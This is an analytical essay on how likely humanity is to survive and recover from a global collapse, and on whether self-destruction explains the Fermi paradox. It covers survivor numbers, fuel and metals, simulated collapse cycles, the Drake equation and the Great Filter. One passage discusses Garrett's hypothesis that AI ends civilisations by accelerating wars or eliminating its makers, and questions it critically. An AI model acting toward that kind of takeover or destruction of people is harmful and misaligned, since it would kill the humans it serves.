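In 2020 the researcher Luisa Rodriguez asked how likely a collapse would be to cause extinction within about a generation. She defined collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's food, water, power, transport and government systems for more than six months, and considered three cases:

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Her view of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
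| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

She argues mainly that the survivors would live in scattered groups, which would run into different problems at different times. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all 800 die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. She estimates that repopulating the Earth would take at least 100 to 1,000 people, so one surviving group could be enough.

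As Rodriguez acknowledges, this calculation treats the groups as independent. A drought in Chile would not harm fishermen in Tasmania, but a germ that persisted in wild animals might reach people in both places. If there were a 5% chance of something that killed every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 5% however many groups there were. Shared causes therefore make the extinction of survivors more likely, whereas in Sotos's model they made an attack less likely.

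Leftover food would give survivors time to learn to farm. In the interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Rodriguez estimated that if half of humanity died, the world's grain stocks would feed the rest for a week or two. If 99% died, there would be a fiftieth as many people to feed, so a two-week supply would last about two years.

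Some of Rodriguez's evidence counts against recovery. In the 1840s, more than one hundred men on the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had lived for centuries, even though the men were fit and well supplied. Most city dwellers would be just as helpless on a farm. But Rodriguez estimates that one to two billion people are subsistence farmers. Even if only a tenth of the survivors among them could carry on, they would number tens of millions in her mildest case. She calls her work a first step, and for this part she relied on popular books, newspaper articles and interviews.

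### How long would rebuilding take?

Rodriguez's three cases do not cover the possibility that the survivors stay poor for ever. In the interview she guessed that recovery would take a couple of thousand years at the longest, since people would know that farming and machines are possible and would have examples to copy. Jehn (2024), on his blog about collapse, estimated that a full recovery from hunting and gathering would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. He allowed around 2,000 years to reach settled farming, another 2,500 to reach a complex pre-industrial society, and 500 more to reach modern industry.

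Either period is short compared with how long humans have existed. Even if the natural risk of extinction were as high as the stricter limit allows, 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of dying out during 5,000 years of rebuilding would be less than 6%.

Jehn's figures come from places where each step happened, so they show how long success takes but give little indication of how likely it is. Complex states arose independently in several parts of the world, but industry arguably arose only once, in Britain, and spread from there. He therefore thinks a return to pre-industrial life is likely and a return to industry quite uncertain. He also doubts the first step, farming, because people lived without it for most of 200,000 years. That worry seems exaggerated, since survivors would inherit wheat, rice and cattle that earlier people had spent thousands of years domesticating.

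Jehn also reports a study by Philip Riris and colleagues, who used radiocarbon dates to trace population declines over the last 30,000 years. Most declines lasted 100 to 500 years, and societies that had suffered more of them recovered faster. Jehn infers that the modern world might recover slowly because it has little experience of such declines. Part of the pattern may arise because a region that takes 2,000 years to recover has less time for further declines.

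The population itself could grow back quickly. At 2.2% a year, the fastest the world's population has ever grown, it would rise tenfold in about a century. Rodriguez estimates 240 years for a farming population, which implies growth of about 1% a year. Europe recovered much more slowly after the Black Death, taking about two centuries to replace the third to a half of its people who had died. At that pace a tenfold rise would take roughly 650 to 1,150 years, though repeated outbreaks of plague slowed Europe's recovery.

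Fast recoveries from local disasters are a poor guide to whether a technological society would recover from collapse. Trains were running in Hiroshima within days of the atomic bombing, but the rest of Japan could send help.

### Knowledge, fuel and metal

The astrobiologist Lewis Dartnell wrote *The Knowledge* (2014) as a manual for starting again. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he said the most useful thing to tell survivors would be that living things too small to see cause disease. Survivors could check this with a microscope. He once made glass over a weekend from sand, seashells and soda ash, and he thinks the Romans could have built a microscope if anyone had told them how.

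In his view, existing libraries would help less than expected because they describe current methods. A modern engineering textbook is written for readers who already have steel, machine tools and electricity. The designer Thomas Thwaites discovered how much such books leave out when he tried to make a toaster from raw materials. According to Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*, he smelted his own ore, and the toaster worked for thirty seconds.

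Small populations can also lose skills. Each generation learns imperfectly, and when there are few learners, none may match the best teacher. Rodriguez mentions Polynesian islanders who forgot how to build boats and were stranded. But the most useful knowledge tends to be the most widely shared. A catastrophe might kill everyone who can perform brain surgery, but some survivors would still know to boil water unless nearly everyone died.

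Fuel is a harder problem than knowledge. Making iron, glass, cement or fertiliser takes a lot of heat, most of which now comes from coal, oil and gas. People have already extracted the oil that was easy to reach. Jehn thinks the easily accessible coal and metals have largely gone too, so that later societies could not use them to start an industrial revolution. Dartnell is less pessimistic about coal, much of which still lies close to the surface in China and Russia.

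He also has the better argument about metals. Mining moves a metal without destroying it. A ruined skyscraper contains far more iron than a hillside of ore, and even rusted steel could be smelted, because rust is iron oxide, which smelters have always used. Metals spread thinly through billions of phones would be much harder to recover.

In a 2015 essay that Long Now quotes, Dartnell wrote that wood could "maybe" replace coal for a fairly small population, "but it would be extremely difficult". The historian E. A. Wrigley calculated that by 1850 England would have needed woodland one and a half times its own size to replace its coal, or a little over one hectare for each of its 17 million or so people. At the same rate, 80 million survivors would need about 90 million hectares, roughly 2% of the world's present forests, while eight billion people would need more than twice all the forest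 there is. Wood might therefore get a depleted world as far as steam engines, but it could not take a population of today's size much further. The survivors' descendants would have to develop solar, wind or water power while they were still few.

### Ten futures in a model

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates societies that collapse and recover repeatedly. Each of its ten imagined futures for humanity lasts 1,000 years and was run 200 times with slightly varied numbers. Every society begins with a stock of resources and uses a fixed amount each year. It collapses when the stock runs out or when a random disaster strikes, then lies dormant for some decades before starting again with a fraction of its original stock. A society counts as active whenever it has resources left.

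One of the ten, "Living with the Land", is simple enough to work out by hand. Its stock of 600 units shrinks by 2.5 a year and so lasts 240 years. After 100 dormant years the society gets back a tenth of the original stock, 60 units, which lasts 24 years. This 124-year cycle fits six times into the remaining 760 years, so the society is active for 240 + 6 × 24 = 384 years out of 1,000, a share of 0.384. The simulation gave 0.381.

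The results for six of the futures show the range:

| Future | Years the first stock lasts | Yearly chance of a disaster | Average number of collapses | Share of time active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Age | No limit | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Transhumanism | 25,000 | 0.05% | None in about two-thirds of runs | 0.99 |
| Deus Ex Machina | 692 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.91 |
| Ouroboros | 615 | 0 | 2 | 0.87 |
| Restoration | 267 | 0.1% | 7.5 | 0.57 |
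| Living with the Land | 240 | 0 | 6.6 | 0.38 |

Seven of the ten futures collapsed in every run. The starting numbers made this almost certain. In six of the seven, the first stock runs out before year 1,000. In the seventh, "Sword of Damocles", that stock would last 1,600 years, but a society with a 0.5% yearly chance of disaster has less than a 1% chance of getting through 1,000 years. The two futures that never collapsed have no depletion and no disasters.

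Blanco and colleagues then varied one number at a time. The rate of depletion and the share of the stock that recovers after a collapse generally made the most difference, except in Sword of Damocles, where the chance of disaster did. They suggest that using fewer resources may matter at least as much as preventing existential hazards. But this ranking depends on the ranges they tried. They varied depletion from 0.1 to 2.5 units a year, and at 0.1 even the smallest stock lasts 4,000 years, which removes one cause of collapse. They never raised the chance of disaster above 0.5% a year.

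Technology has no effect on risk in this model, which is a more serious limit for anyone asking whether technology causes collapse. Technology grows by a fixed amount each year, but neither depletion nor the chance of disaster depends on it. This is why the share of technology that survives a collapse made almost no difference to the results. The researchers chose each future's hazard rate to suit its story and kept it constant. They also say their values for collapse and recovery are "not based on empirical observation", and some are odd. Living with the Land, for example, is supposed to be a low-impact society, but it has the fastest depletion of the ten futures.

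The model shows what would follow if societies lived on limited stocks that partly grew back, but it can't show whether a society would recover, because every society in the model recovers.

In a model where risk grows with technology, the yearly chance of collapse would have to rise as technology advances. If it rose by 0.01 percentage points with every year of progress, and each collapse wiped out all the progress, half of all societies would collapse within about 120 years of starting again. Each recovery would then only lead to another collapse. Whether this would happen in the real world depends on whether the old dangers would return as a society regained its technology.

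### Would the same dangers return?

Some technological risks might return early in a recovery. Dartnell expects a second industrial history to follow a different order from the first, because people would copy some inventions long before they could have thought of them. Weapons could also return early, since a recovering state could dig up the enriched uranium and plutonium in today's warheads instead of building the plants to make them. After 5,000 years, nearly all the uranium and more than four-fifths of the plutonium would still exist. An archive that explained how to make vaccines might also help someone make a dangerous pathogen.

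Even if the same dangers return after each recovery, lasting failure is not certain, because the society gets another chance to become safe. Suppose a society that reaches today's level has a 50% chance of making itself permanently safe, a 45% chance of a collapse from which it recovers, and a 5% chance of ending for good. If it faces the same odds after every recovery, its chance of eventually reaching safety is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. If safety is impossible, and each attempt instead has a 95% chance of a recoverable collapse and a 5% chance of a permanent end, the society will eventually end, after 20 attempts on average. So a high risk of collapse explains lasting failure only if no safe state exists, or if a permanent end is likely compared with reaching safety.

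Earth will stay habitable for about another billion years, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Adaptation to and Recovery from Global Catastrophe*, so there would be plenty of time for further attempts. Fuel is more likely to run out than time. If the remaining shallow coal were enough for only one more industrial revolution, the chance of reaching safety in this example would fall from 91% to about 73%.

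Memory of the first collapse could raise the chance of success at each attempt, but the evidence is mixed. In Japan, people put up stones after past tsunamis to warn later generations not to build below them. The village of Aneyoshi followed the warning on its stone and escaped the 2011 tsunami, but many other places had built on low ground. Memory of the First World War also did not prevent the Second, which began only 21 years after the First ended.

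Over thousands of years, people may even lose the ability to read what was written. Cuneiform, the script of the Sumerians, went out of use in about the first century AD, and nobody could read it again until the nineteenth. Blanco and colleagues compare this problem to marking nuclear waste for people who may not share any language with us. They add that written instructions can't replace practical skill. Aum Shinrikyo's biologists failed because they lacked that skill.

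The survivors' politics may matter more than the records they preserve. In a chapter of *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, concluded that a collapse is unlikely to lead to extinction or be permanent, although he could not rule out either. He was more concerned about which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world. A world that recovered under rival military dictatorships might be less likely than ours to control its weapons.

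Memory of the collapse could also prevent recovery altogether. People who blamed machines for the deaths of billions might refuse to build them again and teach their children to do the same. They could live that way for a very long time without risking nuclear war, but they would have no way to deflect an asteroid.

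## Could self-destruction explain why we see no other civilisations?

Dangerous technology can explain why astronomers have found no other civilisations only if, almost everywhere, it ends civilisations for good or stops them from ever spreading. A collapse that takes 5,000 years to rebuild from would not be enough, because 5,000 years is a tiny part of the galaxy's history of about ten billion years.

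### The Drake equation and Fermi's question

In 1961 the American astronomer Frank Drake wrote down an equation for N, the number of civilisations in the galaxy that others could detect:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L.

R is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e is the average number of habitable planets around each of those stars. f_l is the fraction of habitable planets where life appears, f_i is the fraction of those where life becomes intelligent, and f_c is the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable. L is the average number of years they stay detectable. Multiplying the terms before L gives the rate at which detectable civilisations arise. If one arises every hundred years and each is detectable for 10,000 years, then N, the number detectable at any one time, is 100.

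Astronomers know the first two terms of the Drake equation fairly well, but nobody knows how often life or intelligence appears. The equation also leaves out travel between stars, so it counts a civilisation that has settled a million stars as one.

The absence of other civilisations is puzzling because they could have travelled here by now. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos where everybody was. In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) imagines a probe that lands on an asteroid, builds copies of itself and sends them on to other stars. At a tenth of the speed of light, such probes could reach every planet in the galaxy in a couple of million years, and at a hundredth of the speed of light, in about twenty million. Some planets are billions of years older than Earth, and a single civilisation would have been enough to start the process. The Fermi paradox is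 the conflict between the expectation that some civilisation would have spread through the galaxy by now and the lack of any sign of one.

Hearing no radio signals is much weaker evidence against other civilisations than seeing no settlement. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, cite an estimate that astronomers elsewhere could detect Earth's ordinary radio emissions from about 60 light years away, in a galaxy 100,000 light years across. Settlers could have come here, and they would be visible from far away if they captured most of their stars' light. A survey of 100,000 galaxies found none in which anyone was using more than 85% of the starlight.

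### The Great Filter

*The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) lists nine steps from lifeless matter to a civilisation that spreads through space. The first seven are the right kind of star system, molecules that copy themselves, simple cells, complex cells, sex, animals with many cells, and tool users with big brains. Humanity has reached the eighth step, and the ninth is expansion into space. Since none of the billion trillion stars in view seems to have produced a civilisation that got that far, at least one step must be extremely unlikely. Hanson calls whatever makes it unlikely the Great Filter.

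If the unlikely step is in our past, humanity has already been lucky. If it is still to come, nearly every civilisation like ours fails, and we have no reason to think ours is an exception. So the easier it was for life to get this far, the worse our prospects look. This is why Bostrom hopes that probes find no trace of life on Mars. Bacteria that had arisen there independently would suggest that life starts easily, so the unlikely step would have to come later. The fossil of an animal with a backbone would be far worse news, because it would also rule out most of the later biological steps as the unlikely one.

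Life appeared on Earth within a few hundred million years, but this is weak evidence that life starts easily. Hanson illustrates why with a burglar who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. On average the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. The burglar nearly always fails, but in the rare cases when all five locks open in time, the last three take an average of about 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours. In those cases the hardest lock takes no longer than one ten times easier, because a burglar who spent longer on it ran out of time. Similarly, everyone who studies the history of life lives on a planet where every step needed to produce intelligent life succeeded, so they can infer little about how hard a step was from how long it took.

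Hanson expects most of the filter to lie in biology. He suggests that about nine hard biological steps, the need for a suitable planet, and the danger that humanity soon destroys itself could together explain the silence. Each of these eleven factors would have to cut the chance of a visible civilisation by a hundred on average, for a combined factor of 10^22. At that average, only one civilisation in a hundred would survive the danger of self-destruction, but the other ten factors would still account for most of the filter.

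### Technologies that might end every civilisation

Bostrom argues that a technology could be most of the filter only if virtually every advanced civilisation discovers it and the discovery almost always leads to existential disaster. Asteroids and volcanoes are poor candidates because some civilisations would be lucky enough to escape them. Collapses like those of Rome and the Maya are also poor candidates, because a civilisation on an older planet could have failed a thousand times and still reached Earth hundreds of millions of years ago.

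Sotos suggests that biotechnology could be what ends technical civilisations. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, he applies his model of independent attackers to the whole visible universe. If every civilisation has the same constant hazard rate, half of them end in each median lifetime, and after 80 median lifetimes about one in 10^24 survives. He puts the number of stars in the visible universe at roughly 10^24, so even if every star had started with a civilisation, about one would be expected to remain. With a hazard of 0.1% a year, the median lifetime is about 700 years, and 80 of them take about 56,000 years. Sotos expects every technical species to develop biotechnology because any species that evolved will have inherited diseases it wants to cure. He also expects this to happen before the species settles other stars, because settling them is far harder.

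In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the astronomer Garrett (2024) proposes AI as the cause instead. Some forecasters expect AI far more capable than people within a few decades, while self-sustaining settlements on other planets may take many decades or even centuries. Garrett assumes that this holds everywhere and that AI usually destroys a civilisation while it still has only one planet. It might do so by speeding up a war between rival states, or by getting rid of its makers because they use energy and space. He concludes that L, the time a civilisation remains detectable, is only 100 to 200 years. With optimistic values, the other terms of the Drake equation multiply to 0.01 a year, so N, the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, is 1 or 2, and the galaxy would look empty to anyone in it.

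According to Blanco and colleagues, Wong and Bartlett (2022) argue that a civilisation that spans its planet either grows faster and faster until it collapses ("asymptotic burnout") or deliberately curbs its expansion and settles into a long-term balance ("homeostatic awakening"). If Wong and Bartlett are right, the galaxy may have long-lived civilisations that chose to limit their expansion.

It is easier to believe that every civilisation either destroys itself or limits its growth than that every one destroys itself, since either outcome could keep a civilisation out of sight. But the restraint would have to be almost perfect. A population that grew by just 0.001% a year would multiply about 22,000 times in a million years. Hanson objected that earlier theories of this kind must hold "with a very high reliability", and that their proponents had given no reason to expect this. Imperial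 China gave up ocean exploration for a time, but other peoples went on exploring. Similarly, on a planet with many independent groups, one group that wants to leave is enough to start expansion into space.

### A few exceptions are enough

Sotos's result depends heavily on his assumption that all civilisations are equally dangerous to themselves. He points out that a civilisation is less likely to survive if its members differ in how likely they are to end it. But differences between civilisations, whose effect he does not calculate, greatly increase the share that survive.

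The figures below are therefore not his. They use his 56,000 years and a hazard that varies but averages 0.1% a year. The last column assumes that ten million civilisations have arisen, which would take 100 million years at Carl Sagan's rate of one every ten years.

| Yearly hazard of different civilisations | Share that survive 56,000 years | Survivors out of ten million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% for all of them | About 1 in 10^24 | None |
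| Spread evenly between 0.05% and 0.15% | About 1 in 80 trillion | None |
| Zero for one in a thousand, 0.1% for the rest | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| Spread exponentially around 0.1% | 1.8% | 175,000 |

In the last row, the share of civilisations that survive t years is

1/(1 + 0.001t),

which is 1/57 after 56,000 years. An exponential spread includes many low values, and about 1% of the civilisations have a hazard less than a hundredth of the average. Nearly all the reckless civilisations die early, and the survivors are mostly those that were careful from the start. The same thing happened with the fragile and robust states whose average hazard fell with age although no state became safer.

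The second row shows that civilisations may differ and still all disappear, as long as even the safest runs a substantial risk. So the explanation needs a minimum hazard that no civilisation can get below, however wise or lucky, and not just a high average hazard.

Physics might set a minimum risk of self-destruction for every civilisation, since its laws are the same everywhere, while politics presumably varies. If every curious species tried some experiment that destroyed its planet without warning, careful civilisations would do no better than reckless ones. No one knows of such an experiment. The Moon has survived billions of years of cosmic rays, some with more energy than any particle accelerator can produce.

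All known living things change how their genes work in response to their surroundings. Sotos suggests that a biological weapon could exploit this, and that no defence could stop it without also stopping life. But someone would still have to use the weapon, so the hazard could be very low for a species that is less violent than ours or has only a few members able to make it.

Garrett's theory also requires almost every civilisation to destroy itself before it can spread. This is easy to miss because his N of 1 or 2 counts only the civilisations alive now. If the terms before L multiply to 0.01 a year, a new civilisation arises every century, and about 100 million have arisen in the galaxy's ten billion years. If one in a million of these had survived, a hundred old civilisations would have had plenty of time to spread.

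### What would the AI do next?

An AI that destroys its makers may be as visible as they would have been. Garrett thinks that machines would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread throughout the galaxy. He takes the absence of any sign of them as further evidence of a filter that stops civilisations within a few centuries. But if superintelligent machines usually outlive their makers, something else has to stop the machines, and he does not explain what. His theory works best if AI ends a civilisation before the AI can look after itself, for example by starting a nuclear war that also destroys the power stations it runs on. That would have to happen during a fairly short period of development on nearly every one of 100 million planets.

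The machines might also choose not to spread. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) describes a 2026 article in which Sergey Popov argued that civilisations may come to leave their largest decisions to AI, and that a rational AI may see little point in expanding for prestige or romance. Ivliev, an independent researcher, replies that there are other reasons to expand, such as scientific observation and keeping a copy of one's knowledge somewhere safe, and that expansion would take very little energy. Sending a ten-kilogram probe at a hundredth of the speed of light takes about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, roughly the solar energy that falls on a square kilometre of space near Earth in nine hours. If each probe built two or three more from local materials, one civilisation could fill the region within its reach in about ten million years.

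Ivliev concludes that no civilisation able to do this arose close enough to reach us, because its probes should be here. This is less certain than he suggests. The Solar System clearly has no large alien industry, but nobody has searched it for small machines. He expects the probes to be small and quiet, and a ten-kilogram object in the asteroid belt would be far too faint for today's telescopes.

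Some civilisations might also settle other planets before they develop dangerous AI. Garrett bases his order of events on Earth, where the nearest places to settle are an airless moon and a freezing desert planet. A species with a second habitable world close by would have a strong reason to travel early, and a species that invented computers late would have more time to do so. Garrett also expects AI to be a key tool in settling space, so AI would shorten the dangerous period between its own development and the settlement of other planets.

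A defender of his theory can reply that a second planet offers little protection from a superintelligence, which could follow the settlers there. This seems right, and settlement probably protects people better from germs than from AI. But this reply makes the problem of visible machines worse, because an AI that follows settlers across space is already spreading.

### Is there a paradox at all?

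Sandberg and colleagues argue that there was never a good reason to expect the galaxy to be full of civilisations, which is the premise of all these explanations for why it looks empty. People usually put a single best guess into each term of the Drake equation, which treats very uncertain quantities as if they were known.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses a simple example to show how relying on best guesses can hide a large chance that the galaxy is empty. Suppose nine factors, multiplied together, give the chance that a star produces a civilisation, and each could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If every factor is set to its best guess of 0.1, the chance per star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance that it has none would be less than one in 10^43. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is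 empty 21% of the time. This is because several factors may be low at once, which makes a civilisation so unlikely that even 100 billion stars will probably produce none.

The real uncertainty is far greater than in the example. Nobody knows how the first self-copying molecules formed, how large a volume of suitable chemicals they needed, or how long this usually takes. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that reasonable values for the rate at which life begins cover at least 200 orders of magnitude. When they put ranges for all the terms into the Drake equation, the average for N is 27 million, but there is a 52% chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that it is alone in the observable universe. The average is high only because N is enormous in a minority of the possible galaxies.

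Taking the silence into account raises the 52% to between 53% and 99.6%. The low figure is based only on a search of 1,000 stars that found nothing, and the high one on the absence of any settlement in our part of the galaxy. In both cases, the silence mainly lowers the estimate of how often life begins. The median estimate for the origin of life falls by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, while the median for L falls by about half at most. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is "only very weak evidence" about whether humanity will soon die out.

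Critics can object that the researchers themselves chose the range of 200 orders of magnitude for how easily life begins. But the result changes little if life is assumed to begin ten billion times more easily, because the range still includes values low enough to leave the galaxy empty. The researchers also tried relying less on their own judgement by combining other scientists' published estimates for each term, and still found a 30% chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy. Their conclusion about extinction would change if the uncertainty about the steps in our past shrank to less than seven orders of magnitude. Discovering life that arose independently on another planet might greatly reduce that uncertainty, and Bostrom worries about finding life on Mars for a similar reason.

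### How long do signals last?

Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, start from the opposite assumption, that every Earth-like planet eventually produces a technological civilisation. They suppose that the galaxy has a million such planets, each habitable for five billion years. The average number of civilisations alive at once is then

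N = 1,000,000 × L / 5,000,000,000,

and for N to be no more than 1, L can be no more than 5,000 years. They stress that this is an upper limit and not a prediction. It also depends heavily on the assumptions. Within their own range of 100,000 to ten million planets, the limit runs from 50,000 years down to 500. If only one suitable planet in a thousand produces a civilisation, it rises from 5,000 years to five million.

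Their case for common life rests partly on how soon it appeared on Earth, but the example of the locks shows that this is weak evidence. They also claim, mistakenly, that if anyone in the galaxy had broadcast within the last 100,000 years, the signals should be reaching us now. A planet can receive a twenty-year broadcast for only twenty years. If a civilisation 10,000 light years away sent a signal 50,000 years ago and then stopped, the signal passed Earth 40,000 years ago.

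*Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (Balbi and Grimaldi, 2024) suggests that signals may follow Lindy's law, under which the longer something has lasted, the longer it can be expected to continue. The hazard rate would then fall with age, whereas risk that grows with technology would make it rise. The paper's argument is based on energy use rather than self-destruction. A transmitter uses more energy the longer it runs, so few civilisations will keep one going for long, but those that have managed to supply the energy once can probably keep doing so. In the paper's formula, the number of signals that last L years is proportional to L^(−α), and Lindy's law in its usual form requires α to be greater than 2.

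Astronomers had mostly expected the first signal they found to come from a very old source, because long-lasting signals are easier to catch. This holds if α is between 1 and 2. But if α is 3, short signals are so much more common that the first one found would have a 95% chance of lasting less than 20 years in all. For one signal to be detectable from Earth at a typical moment, about ten billion transmitters would need to have existed, roughly one for each year of the galaxy's history.

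On these assumptions, a great many civilisations could have come and gone without our hearing from them. Even an L of 20 years would not mean that civilisations had died out, because they may switch off their transmitters to save money. But the model does not explain the absence of settlers, which is the harder part of the paradox.

Blanco and colleagues add that civilisations may be detectable only between collapses, so we might see none because they are dormant for long periods. But even in the least active future they model, civilisations are active 38% of the time, which would cut N, the number of detectable civilisations, by less than a factor of three. Their paper, Ivliev's and Rahvar and Rouhani's are all preprints, which researchers can post before peer review.

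### What does the silence imply for humanity?

How worrying the silence is depends mainly on how common one thought civilisations were to begin with. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to the idea that technology destroys practically every civilisation, and considers this separate from the question of how often civilisations arise. If they arose often and usually survived, we would probably see them, so the silence rules out that combination. The 1% then rises by an amount that depends on the other belief:

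| Earlier belief that civilisations hardly ever arise | Chance of near-universal self-destruction, given the silence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |

Seeing no other civilisations gives good reason for alarm to someone who is almost certain that the galaxy should be full of them, but it should hardly change the mind of anyone who finds the origin of life as mysterious as Sandberg and colleagues do. The figures would be lower for anyone who thinks other civilisations may be hiding or staying at home.

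The silence isn't reassuring either. If civilisations hardly ever arise, the sky would look just as empty whether humanity's chance of destroying itself this century was 1% or 50%. An empty sky also can't show which technology is the most dangerous or how likely a survivable collapse is, so the evidence for those risks has to come from Earth.

If nearly every civilisation destroys itself, ordinary caution is unlikely to save ours, because many of the others must also have seen no other civilisations, concluded that civilisations tend to destroy themselves, and taken precautions that failed. To survive, humanity would need to do something that hardly any of them did, without knowing what they tried.

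Evidence from Mars could change these estimates within a few decades. In 2025 NASA scientists reported minerals in a Martian rock that microbes might have made, though chemistry without life might also explain them. Even a clear fossil would not settle how easily life begins, because asteroid impacts have thrown rocks from one planet to the other, and Martian microbes could be related to life on Earth. Hanson points out that if they were, we would learn little from finding them.
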